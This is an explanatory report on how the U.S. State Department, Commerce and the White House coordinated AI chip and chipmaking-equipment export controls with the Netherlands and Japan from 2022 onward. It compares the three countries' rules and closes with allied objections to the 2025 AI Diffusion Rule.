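# U.S. State Department coordination with allies on AI chip export controls

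## Why did the United States need its allies, and what does the State Department do?

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software, technology or services abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the U.S. Commerce Department, writes and administers these rules, as it does for other goods with both civilian and military uses. Some of the machines come only from companies in the Netherlands and Japan, so the policy depends on the cooperation of the Dutch and Japanese governments. The State Department ordinarily handles relations with foreign governments, but on these controls it shares the work with Commerce, other departments and the White House, and has often not led it.

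### The rule of 7 October 2022

The White House was involved in the policy from the start. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that BIS began work in spring 2022. BIS drew on information that the National Security Council, the president's security staff, had supplied in January. In September the national security advisor announced that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States now aimed for as large a lead as possible. BIS issued the rule a few weeks later and put it into force before the public comment period ended, partly to prevent stockpiling.

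The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) put the most powerful AI chips, and computers containing them, on the bureau's control list and required a licence to send them to China. BIS would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant could persuade it otherwise. The controls covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, and Nvidia responded with modified versions for Chinese customers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). BIS has since loosened its policy for the Nvidia H200 and similar chips. Under its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), it reviews applications for these chips case by case if they meet certain security requirements.

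BIS controlled chipmaking equipment in two ways. It required a licence to send any buyer in China eleven types of machine used only to make advanced chips. It also required a licence for any item under U.S. jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knew it was going to a factory in China that makes logic chips at 16 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean newer generations) or comparably advanced memory chips. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips. SMIC's 14-nanometre plants faced refusal on all American equipment, while its 28-nanometre plants could still buy general-purpose tools. BIS reviewed licence applications case by case for plants in China owned by companies from trusted countries.

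The remaining restriction required "U.S. persons", a term that covers companies as well as individuals, to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. Support included shipping a machine, arranging the shipment or servicing it, even if the machine fell outside American export rules. BIS relied on an existing power to restrict help with weapons of mass destruction. It reasoned that China's policy of fusing civilian and military industry made it hard for an American supplier to tell which chips would end up in missile or nuclear programmes.

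### Why acting alone would weaken with time

The Bureau of Industry and Security called its controls unilateral and promised to replace them with multilateral ones if an international regime adopted any. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* quotes a U.S. official who conceded that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

One worry was backfilling, in which a foreign supplier sells China what American firms no longer may. American companies dominated several kinds of equipment, such as the deposition and etching tools that lay down and carve away material on a chip, and nearly every Chinese chip factory depended on them. Dutch and Japanese companies had increasingly kept out of these niches because the research would have cost billions of dollars for a small share of the market. Barring American firms from China could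 make that research worthwhile. By CSIS's rough estimate, China would need decades to replace the lost machines on its own, but only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Whatever the exact timing, a supplier that captured the Chinese market would also gain the revenue to challenge American firms elsewhere.

Lithography posed a different problem because American firms had almost nothing of their own to withhold. Lithography machines use light and a patterned plate to print circuits on silicon wafers. In 2019, Dutch and Japanese companies held more than 99 percent of the world market for lithography steppers and scanners, the machines that do the printing. China's leading lithography company was more than fifteen years behind them. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. The previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet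 (DUV), projects light through water. It dates from the mid-2000s, but factories can still use it to make advanced chips by patterning the same layer several times. The Dutch government stopped licensing EUV machines for China in 2019, but in October 2022 ASML could still sell older types there.

The United States needed allies more for controls on chipmaking equipment than for controls on chips, because many of the companies that design advanced chips are American, while American equipment makers face foreign rivals. Two companies told GAO that poor international coordination hurt the equipment makers more.

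The Biden administration consulted allies, then imposed export controls without them. According to CSIS, it did so because Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could, and because American officials wanted to show that they would not ask allies to bear costs the United States had refused to bear. The Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding with Washington in January 2023.

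### The foreign direct product rule and the Wassenaar Arrangement

American law allowed the United States to restrict some foreign machines without an ally's consent. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require an American licence for foreign-made goods produced with American technology, software or equipment. BIS applied the rule to chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, in 2020. It created new versions for advanced chips and supercomputers in October 2022, and extended the rule to much more chipmaking equipment in December 2024.

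Under the 2024 version, the United States has a power over foreign-made equipment that no ally can match. For example, a South Korean company might design and build an etching machine in South Korea, using a control unit that contains a chip from a Taiwanese factory that runs on American tools. BIS treats that chip as American in origin, and any amount of such content can bring the whole machine under U.S. licensing when a Chinese chipmaker orders it. CSIS concludes that practically all chips now count as American for this purpose, because practically every chip in the world passes through American equipment at some point.

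A rule of this kind still works better when the foreign government helps. Taiwan announced that it would support enforcement of the 2022 version. The MATCH Act, a 2026 U.S. bill, addresses how far to press such rules on firms whose governments have not agreed.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, the established forum for agreeing export controls, was of little use. Its 42 members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods to control. Its Cold War predecessor, CoCom, was a closed group of most NATO members plus Japan and Australia that coordinated controls against the Soviet bloc and China. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), a report for Congress, describes how the members dissolved CoCom in 1994 and joined with other states two years later to found Wassenaar, whose broad membership includes Russia. Additions to the lists require consensus, so Russia can block them, and even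 in favourable conditions an addition can take up to three years. The founding document also rules out controls "directed against any state or group of states", while the October 2022 rule applied to China by name. Compliance with the lists is also voluntary. American officials therefore turned to diplomacy with small groups of like-minded governments.

### What State does in Washington

According to GAO, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) alone drafts the chip rules, and seven departments, including State, review the drafts. State also reviews licence applications alongside Commerce, Defense and Energy, helps to settle disputes about them, deals with foreign governments over the rules and takes part in the U.S. delegation to Wassenaar. BIS had classed the new chips and machines under "regional stability", which *Part 750*, its regulation on licence processing, lists among State's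 primary concerns.

State also has a vote on the committee that amends the Entity List, the U.S. list of foreign organisations to which exports need a special licence. Commerce chairs the committee, and Defense and Energy hold the other votes. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove or change an entry. State therefore cannot stop an addition that the other three favour, but it can delay a removal until someone appeals to a higher authority. The October 2022 rule widened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security recorded that the committee's member agencies had approved this change, one of the few points in the rule where State's consent is on record.

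When agencies disagree about an export licence, they can take the dispute to successively higher levels of review under a process that President Clinton created by executive order in 1995. For example, an American company might apply to sell a machine to a Chinese factory, and Commerce might want to approve the sale while State wants to refuse it.

- BIS has nine days to refer the application. State then has thirty to recommend refusal and cite its legal grounds, and if it stays silent BIS may assume that it has no objection.
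- The disagreement goes to the Operating Committee. State has a representative there, but the chair, a Commerce official, makes the decision, within fourteen days.
- State has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides by majority vote within eleven days. The appeal must come from an official in a post that requires Senate confirmation.
- If State loses again, the Secretary of State has five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board. There the secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy vote, with Commerce in the chair, again within eleven days.
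- A secretary on the losing side has five more days to take the case to the president.

These periods add up to ninety days, the limit for resolving an application or referring it to the president. The count pauses for certain steps, including the Secretary of State's request for a foreign government's assurance about how the buyer will use the goods, when a licence depends on one.

State can slow a licence and make it politically harder to grant, but it can be outvoted at every level below the president. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that officials from State, Defense and Energy said BIS did not give them ready access to all the relevant information. Reviewing officials said they had sometimes recommended refusal just to trigger the dispute process, where more information came out. They also complained that BIS had removed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS answered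 that the conditions were redundant or did not fit the transaction. Commerce accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, then told GAO in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further.

### Who at State handles chips

It is harder to establish which people at State do this work. The department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls licenses weapons and munitions, not commercial chips, so an office in the nonproliferation bureau is more likely to do it. *Office of Conventional Arms Threat Reduction*, a State Department web page archived in 2008, describes that office as the bureau's lead on dual-use goods connected with conventional weapons. A fuller department description, archived a year later, adds that the office led on Wassenaar dual-use controls, reviewed applications to export high-performance computers and represented State on the Operating Committee. Both descriptions predate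 the chip controls by more than a decade, and the GAO table lists only departments, so these sources do not show who held the role after 2022.

Accounts of the diplomacy since then tend to name agencies other than State. When senior officials prepared to travel to the Netherlands for export-control talks in November 2022, the South China Morning Post's *Dutch minister says can't blindly follow US diktat* named only one of them, Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 describes the bureau's work with the U.S. Trade Representative to put export-control commitments into trade agreements. On the remaining gaps over chipmaking equipment, it mentions only "partner agencies". State's diplomats may have done a good deal in embassies and closed meetings, but the public record does not show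 how much.

### The campaign against an EUV sale, 2018 to 2019

An episode from before the rule shows a Secretary of State's part much more clearly. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer. ASML never named the customer, though press reports identified it as SMIC. The machine did not ship. In January 2020 Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* gave an account of why.

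Little of that account is on the record. In The Hague on 3 June 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo publicly asked allies not to "do anything that would endanger our shared security interest", but he did not mention chip equipment. A public Dutch database showed that ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June and no new one followed in the eight weeks a renewal would normally take. ASML said it was still waiting for a decision on a new request. A Dutch foreign ministry spokeswoman said only that such licences were a matter of sovereign discretion. The White House declined to comment, and the State Department did not reply.

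Reuters based its account of the U.S. pressure on unnamed sources. Three described at least four rounds of talks with Dutch officials. Others said that Defense Department officials had met their Dutch counterparts several times, including at the Dutch embassy in Washington. Three sources said that Pompeo, during his June visit, personally urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale. A former U.S. official said that when Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, Deputy National Security Advisor Charles Kupperman raised the matter and Rutte received an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology.

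Reuters judged that the pressure appeared to have worked, but the dates support a narrower claim. The licence had already lapsed when Rutte reached the White House, so the intelligence report could have influenced only the decision not to renew it. Pompeo's visit came four weeks before the lapse, but Reuters' account includes no public statement from a Dutch official that the visit was decisive.

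American officials relied on persuasion because they had found no legal way to stop the sale. At the time, the United States could require a licence for many high-technology goods shipped to China from a third country if American components made up more than 25 percent of their value. Two sources said Commerce audited the EUV machine, and one of them said it fell short of the threshold.

The persuasion also caused resentment. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that a senior U.S. official told the Dutch in 2019 that "good allies" did not sell such machines to China, and hinted that ASML depended on American parts. Dutch officials had already been through this when they met Estevez's delegation in late 2022, and this time the American request also covered the older machines that ASML was still selling to China.

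## What did the Netherlands and Japan adopt in 2023, and how far did it match the American rules?

The Dutch and Japanese governments began requiring export licences for more kinds of advanced chipmaking equipment between July and September 2023. They listed particular machines, as the United States did, but did not follow it in naming China, blacklisting Chinese chipmakers or stopping their own engineers from working in advanced Chinese factories. A Chinese factory could therefore still get kinds of goods and help from the Netherlands and Japan that American companies could no longer supply.

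### The talks of January 2023

The White House led the talks that produced these rules. President Biden raised chip controls with the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, on 13 January 2023 and discussed them with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, four days later. Dawn's *Biden, Japanese PM Kishida held 'very productive' talks on China export controls* (2023) quotes Kurt Campbell, the White House coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, as saying Kishida replied that he was studying the issue carefully and would respond appropriately. Japan's ambassador in Washington called the issue complicated and said it needed coordination with industry.

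The White House's official accounts of the two meetings do not refer to export controls on China. The *Joint Statement by President Biden and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida of Japan* (2023) promises "protection and promotion" of important technologies, including semiconductors. The *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with Prime Minister Mark Rutte* (2023) mentions secure supply chains and critical technologies. But the White House press secretary confirmed that the chip restrictions "did come up" with Rutte, according to International Business Times' *U.S. President Biden and Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte meet* (2023).

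The main evidence of the State Department's part is the White House list of attendees for the Rutte meeting, reproduced in *Pool Reports of January 17, 2023* (Figueroa Hernandez, 2023). It included Secretary of State Antony Blinken, the U.S. ambassador to the Netherlands and the assistant secretary of state for Europe, alongside Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan. The leaders also discussed Ukraine, so the list does not show that State's officials worked on chips. Two days earlier, according to the same pool reports, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that American pressure did not mean the Netherlands had to "sign on the dotted line" and that it would not do so.

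Sullivan led further talks with Dutch and Japanese officials in Washington that ended on 27 January. *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch* (Durbin and Madhani, 2023) reported that a White House spokesman confirmed the talks but would not say whether they had produced a deal on chips. Two days later, an unnamed source told the reporters that there was a deal. ASML said it did not know the details.

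Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because the governments still had details to settle. CSIS inferred from the October 2022 rule and the strengths of Dutch and Japanese industry that the United States wanted both countries to stop their companies from backfilling and to keep advanced lithography machines out of China. People with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the understanding covered both aims.

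All three governments kept the terms secret, and fear of Chinese retaliation seems to have been the main reason. Both allies had companies with business in China to protect. According to Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023), this also helps to explain why each planned to write its own measures instead of copying the American ones. Rutte said the material was so sensitive that his government would discuss it only "in a very limited way". Parts of the understanding may never become public, because a government can start refusing most licences for a product without changing any published rule.

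### The Dutch regulation

Schreinemacher told the Dutch parliament on 8 March 2023 that new controls were coming. Her letter, reproduced in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), gave three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependence and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. She described the choice of machines as "surgical". She mentioned talks with "international partners" but named neither China nor the United States. She wrote that the government would also propose the controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement but expected little progress there because Russia could block them.

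The government published the rule on 30 June and put it into force on 1 September. The Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), the text in the official gazette, requires a licence to send six kinds of product anywhere outside the European Union:

- advanced lithography machines
- three kinds of deposition equipment, each for a specific step in making advanced chips
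- pellicles for EUV lithography, which are thin films that protect the plate carrying the circuit pattern
- machines that make those pellicles

It also covers specially designed parts and related software and technology.

Two measurements decide whether the rule covers a DUV machine. The first is the smallest feature the machine can print in one exposure, which must be 45 nanometres or less:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

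The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. Advanced DUV machines use 193-nanometre light, so a machine meets the 45-nanometre test if its aperture is at least about 1.07. An aperture above 1 requires a liquid between the lens and the wafer, so the formula covers immersion machines but not "dry" ones that use the same light. The Wassenaar list also has a 45-nanometre limit, but CSIS found that the list's formula covers only EUV machines.

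The second measurement is overlay, which is how accurately the machine lines up a new pattern with one already on the wafer. Accurate overlay matters when a factory patterns the same layer several times to make advanced chips. The Dutch rule covered machines with an overlay error of 1.50 nanometres or less, so ASML could still sell older, less accurate immersion machines without a Dutch licence.

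The Netherlands based its controls on Article 9 of EU Regulation 2021/821, which lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. CSIS had expected the Dutch to use Article 4, which covers goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Article 9 gave them wider grounds, and the Dutch explanatory note cites advanced conventional weapons as well as weapons of mass destruction, along with the long-term security of the Netherlands and its allies. Article 9 also allowed the minister to act by regulation, although ASML had believed that parliament would need to pass new laws.

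The Dutch government expected 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year after that. According to Computable, a Dutch technology publication, the foreign ministry stressed that it would decide each application separately and that the rule was not an export ban.

### Japan's 23 types of equipment

Japan adopted a longer list, raising the number of controlled categories of chipmaking equipment from 10 to 33, according to *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumoto and Zhang, 2023). Its trade ministry, METI, published a draft on 31 March 2023, issued the final rule on 23 May and put it into force on 23 July. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 already allowed METI to license exports of sensitive goods, so it only had to amend a ministerial ordinance.

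Of Japan's 23 additions, 11 are for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection, according to the IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024). Japan's test for immersion lithography uses the same formula as the Dutch one but has no overlay limit, so on paper Japan controlled older immersion machines that the Netherlands still did not.

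Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said the controls were meant to prevent military use and supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement, taking account of other countries' latest controls, according to CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a Japanese summary of the draft. The controls apply to every destination, as shown in CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), a translation of the final documents.

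Japan's licensing procedure nevertheless treats China differently. Exporters can use a simplified procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, but generally need individual licences for China, according to Jiji Press's *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023). The one exception, according to Nakagawa and colleagues, is a bulk licence for repeated sales to the same established customer. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial.

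Both Commerce and State took part in later cooperation with Japan. Commerce and METI reaffirmed in May 2023 that they would cooperate on export controls, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. That November, Blinken and Raimondo met Japan's foreign and trade ministers in San Francisco (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Joint Statement of the Japan-U.S. Economic Policy Consultative Committee*, 2023). Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted US-Japan statement under Partnership for Growth and Innovation including export controls* (2023) lists closer cooperation on export controls among the meeting's aims.

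### Where the three systems differed

The table compares the rules in late 2023. It draws largely on the comparison of legal powers by CSIS.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Advanced chips and a list of chipmaking machines, which BIS enlarged in October 2023 | Six kinds of product, plus parts, software and technology | 23 new types of equipment, plus technology |
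| Named countries | China | None; covers all exports outside the EU | None; covers all destinations, with easier licences for some |
| Named companies | Entity List, including Chinese chipmakers | No export-control list; only sanctions can target a company | A list limited to weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses |
| End use | Advanced chip production in China, as well as weapons | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses; EU law may allow more | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
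| Services | "U.S. persons" need a licence to support advanced chip production in China | Only for weapons of mass destruction | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
| Reach abroad | Foreign direct product rule | No equivalent | No equivalent |

The three governments have different rules on services and end use partly because they interpret similar powers differently. All three can restrict help with weapons of mass destruction, but only the United States counts support for advanced chip production in China as that kind of help.

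Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce official, predicted most of these gaps in Senate testimony in February 2023. He also pointed out a gap that the table leaves out, which is that the allies would have no special controls on goods for Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment. Dutch and Japanese companies could therefore supply customers that their American competitors could not.

Export controls are easier to avoid when they don't cover goods made abroad. In 2019, for example, Japan required individual licences to send certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. A World Bank analysis cited by CSIS found that Japanese companies responded by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries. This was legal because Japan had no rule like the American one for goods made abroad.

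### One factory, three orders

Suppose that in late 2023 a Chinese-owned factory making 14-nanometre logic chips orders machines from three countries.

The factory orders an ordinary cleaning machine, which is on no control list, from an American company. The company knows what the factory makes, so it needs a licence, and BIS will presume that the application should be refused. American engineers also need a licence to help the factory run its advanced production line, even if they work only on foreign machines.

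If a factory orders an immersion lithography machine with an overlay error of 1.4 nanometres from ASML, ASML applies for a Dutch export licence through customs, naming the buyer, the end user and the final destination. Customs can ask for the contract and a statement of how the factory will use the machine. The government then weighs the application against its three aims. It may well refuse, but the published rule does not require it to. If the factory chooses an older machine with an error of 2.0 nanometres, ASML needs no Dutch licence, although American rules might still apply because of the machine's American parts.

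If the factory orders another immersion machine from a Japanese company, the company needs a METI licence regardless of the machine's overlay accuracy. If the factory instead orders an ordinary cleaning machine outside the 23 controlled types, the company can normally ship it without a licence and send engineers to install and maintain it. That machine then replaces the one the American company could not sell, which is the backfilling that Washington had set out to prevent.

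### Closing the gaps in 2024

In April 2024 the United States pressed the Netherlands over the servicing of machines already in China. Lithography machines need maintenance and spare parts for years after they are sold, so a ban on new sales takes much longer to affect production if servicing continues. The Dutch rule already required licences for specially designed parts and for technology needed to use the listed machines, but it did not stop Dutch engineers from servicing them. In June American officials asked allies to extend restrictions to more Chinese factories and more types of equipment.

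The Dutch government closed the gap for older immersion machines in September 2024. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), published on 6 September and in force the next day, extended the licence requirement to machines with an overlay error of up to 2.40 nanometres. The government expected only nine extra applications at first and five a year after that, and ASML expected no impact on its business, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands Expands Chip Equipment Controls; ASML Expects No Impact* (2024).

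METI published Japan's changes in July, and they took effect one day after the Dutch ones. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024), a briefing on the amendment, describes revised technical thresholds for some of the 23 types. The amendment also added new items, including quantum computers, certain scanning electron microscopes and the technology for making a newer kind of transistor. METI said it had considered other countries' controls and wanted a level playing field. These steps brought the lists closer together but did not remove the differences over services and named companies.

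On 2 December 2024 BIS used American law to close some of the remaining gaps, adding 140 companies to the Entity List and widening the foreign direct product rule. Raimondo said that month that she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea".

The new rule exempted countries with equivalent controls, including the Netherlands and Japan, but covered South Korean chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. CSIS notes that South Korea could gain an exemption by adopting equivalent controls. An ally could therefore keep control of its own companies' exports by writing rules that the United States accepted. The MATCH Act of 2026 would put similar pressure on allies, with a deadline.

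### Tightening since 2025

The Dutch government expanded its list again from 1 April 2025. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) added more deposition equipment, tools that measure wafers or find tiny defects on them, and software for designing the patterned plates used in DUV lithography. It also covers upgrades that let an immersion machine process at least 1 percent more wafers an hour, which restricts one way China could make more chips with the machines it already has. ASML again expected no impact, according to ThePrint's *Netherlands to expand export controls on semiconductor equipment*.

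In 2023 Schreinemacher hoped that other EU members would adopt the Dutch controls, but doubted that many would, since few countries make the controlled machines. In September 2025 the European Commission added part of the Dutch list, including the most accurate immersion machines, to the list that binds all EU members, with effect from 15 November. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) shows that older immersion machines, upgrades and measuring tools remained under Dutch national control.

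In January 2025, Japan proposed further controls on chip-testing and measuring equipment, design software, materials and chips. CSIS translated the proposal in *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025). METI put a new round of controls into force on 28 May. Its briefing on that round, *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025), presents the additions as part of international cooperation to keep important technologies out of military use.

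The Netherlands and Japan still make their own decisions on export controls. In July 2026, the Dutch foreign ministry answered parliamentary questions about American concerns that EUV technology had reached China. It said that it was in constant contact with the United States and that each country ultimately decides its own policy.

### China's response

China objected before the allies had published anything. In January 2023 its foreign ministry urged "the relevant countries" to protect the trading system and said this would serve their own long-term interests. China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, warned more bluntly in an interview that "China won't just swallow this". CSIS dates the interview to March 2022, but March 2023, when the Dutch announced their controls, fits his words better.

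When Japan issued its rule in May, China's commerce ministry called it an abuse of export controls and a serious departure from free trade, according to Chinascope's *Japan Officially Introduced Export Control Measures for Semiconductor Equipment*, which summarises a report in the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

In July 2023, within days of the Dutch regulation's publication, China announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in making semiconductors. Mayer Brown (2023) described the measure as potentially related to the Dutch rule. The timing suggests a link, but doesn't show whether China was responding to the Dutch, the Japanese or the Americans. In October 2024 China issued a regulation allowing for its own version of the Entity List, and it can now apply some controls to particular countries and to goods outside its borders. In these respects, China's powers resemble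 the American system more than the allies' powers do.

### What happened to equipment sales

Chinese companies stockpiled foreign chipmaking equipment before the allied controls took full effect, according to CSIS. It cites a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data, which found that China imported $5 billion of the equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of the imports came from the Netherlands and Japan. The two governments had announced their plans in March, which gave buyers four months before the Japanese rule took effect and almost six before the Dutch one did.

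Stockpiling is a plausible explanation, but these figures cannot separate it from other causes. Large state subsidies were also helping Chinese companies build factories for older kinds of chips, which need many machines that no country had restricted. The totals do not give separate amounts for advanced and ordinary machines, or for Dutch and Japanese sales.

The figures also cannot show whether the controls worked, because the Japanese rule was in force for only the last nine days of the period and the Dutch rule had not started. A useful test would compare sales of the listed machines to Chinese-owned factories before and after each rule took effect, and check whether sales of unlisted machines rose in their place. The Dutch forecasts of licence applications are not a substitute for this test, because they do not show how many applications the government refused or how many customers did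 not order because they expected a refusal.

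## Why did the AI Diffusion Rule offend allies, and what followed its rescission?

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, including close American partners such as Poland, Portugal and Israel. Several governments complained that the rule ranked them below other allies without explaining why. Washington needed less help from allies to ration chips than to control chipmaking equipment, and the governments it offended this time were customers. The Biden administration released the rule a week before leaving office, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind it, before companies had to comply.

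### How the rule worked

Before 2025, sellers needed American licences for advanced AI chips mainly when the buyer was in China or another country of concern, or belonged to a company based in one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the requirement to the whole world, then relaxed it for some buyers, depending largely on where they had their headquarters. It also covered the weights of the most powerful unpublished AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The rule sorted countries into three tiers:

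- The first tier contained the United States and 18 partners. Ten were EU members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), and the others were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass them on improperly.
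- The second tier contained most of the world, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Buyers there faced limits on computing power.
- The third tier contained China, Russia and 20 other countries, plus Macau, according to the list in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. BIS kept its existing strict controls on them.

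BIS chose the first-tier countries because their governments had taken steps to stop advanced technology from leaking and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies.

BIS set the second-tier limits in total processing performance (TPP), which combines the number of operations a chip performs each second with the precision of those operations. Each country could receive 790,000,000 TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* equates another of the rule's limits, 5,064,000,000 TPP, with about 320,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The country limit in H100s follows from that:

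5,064,000,000 ÷ 320,000 = 15,825 TPP per H100

790,000,000 ÷ 15,825 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounded this to 50,000 advanced chips. The table converts the other limits the same way.

| Limit for second-tier countries | TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
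| Country limit, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| Country limit with a government agreement | up to 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| One approved company in one country, by 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

Because the limits applied to total computing power, they allowed fewer chips as chips became faster. CH++, a Swiss non-profit, calculated that Switzerland's allocation would cover only about 16,500 chips of the latest generation.

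Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a seller would have needed a licence to supply a Polish company with 5,000 H100s for a data centre in Warsaw, because the order, at about 79 million TPP, was too large for the small-order exception. BIS would have presumed that it should approve the sale, which would have used a tenth of Poland's allocation. Once other buyers had taken the rest, BIS would have refused further licences. A German company could have bought the same chips for Berlin without a licence, but a Polish-owned company there could not, because the exemption also depended on where the parent company was headquartered.

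The Polish company could have avoided the country limit by meeting detailed security standards and passing a review by several agencies, which would have made it an approved buyer with its own, larger allocation. A large American cloud company could have won approval for most of the world at once and placed up to 7 percent of its computing power in Poland. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that the chips it placed there would not have counted against Poland's limit. The limit would therefore have most restricted local companies that lacked approval and whose orders were too large for the small-order exception.

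A second-tier government could also have negotiated a higher limit. BIS was willing to raise a country's limit by up to 100 percent if its government gave assurances that it would protect the chips, but the country would have remained in the second tier. The White House described agreements that would also bring the country's export controls, clean energy policy and technology security into line with American efforts. The rule named State and Commerce as the departments that would lead these talks, and State would have joined Commerce, Defense and Energy in reviewing the limits each year.

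### The case for the rule

BIS justified the rule mainly as a way to prevent diversion, the transfer of chips to buyers the United States had not approved. It cited public reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries outside the existing controls. With a worldwide licence requirement, BIS could have seen who was buying chips and where they went, and attached security conditions to large sales. According to the Congressional Research Service, the rule also aimed to restrict Chinese companies' use of cloud services to access chips in other countries.

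BIS also wanted to keep the largest chip clusters, which developers use to train the most advanced models, in the United States and a few trusted countries. It set the limits for approved companies about 12 months behind the computing power it expected the leading models to need. Buyers under the country limit could develop "any AI models short of the frontier".

This second aim explains the country limits better than preventing diversion does. A smuggler can do harm with a few thousand chips, and under the small-order exception a buyer could still have received about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The country limit would have restrained a country's AI development even if none of its chips reached China. Switzerland's economics minister, Guy Parmelin, raised this possibility when he publicly asked why his country was in the second tier. "Are they security concerns?" he said. "Is it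 to slow down development in Switzerland?"

### Protest in Brussels and Warsaw

The European Commission objected on the day of the rule's release. The *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The commissioners said they had raised their concerns with the Biden administration and hoped to work with the next one.

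The rule created a problem for the European Commission by splitting the EU, with ten member states in the first tier and 17 in the second. The second tier included Austria, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and every member state in central and eastern Europe. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) records a complaint from MEPs that the division threatened the single market, in which companies are supposed to operate on equal terms across borders. The exemption's headquarters test lends this complaint some support, because a company headquartered in a second-tier member state would still have been at a disadvantage when operating in a first-tier one.

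Poland protested most persistently, and its account gives an unusually clear view of the State Department at work. In a letter to the speaker of parliament, the deputy digital minister, Standerski (2025), listed the government's steps:

- On 14 January, Polish officials told U.S. embassy staff that Poland belonged among America's closest allies. The Americans could not say which factors had kept it out of the first tier.
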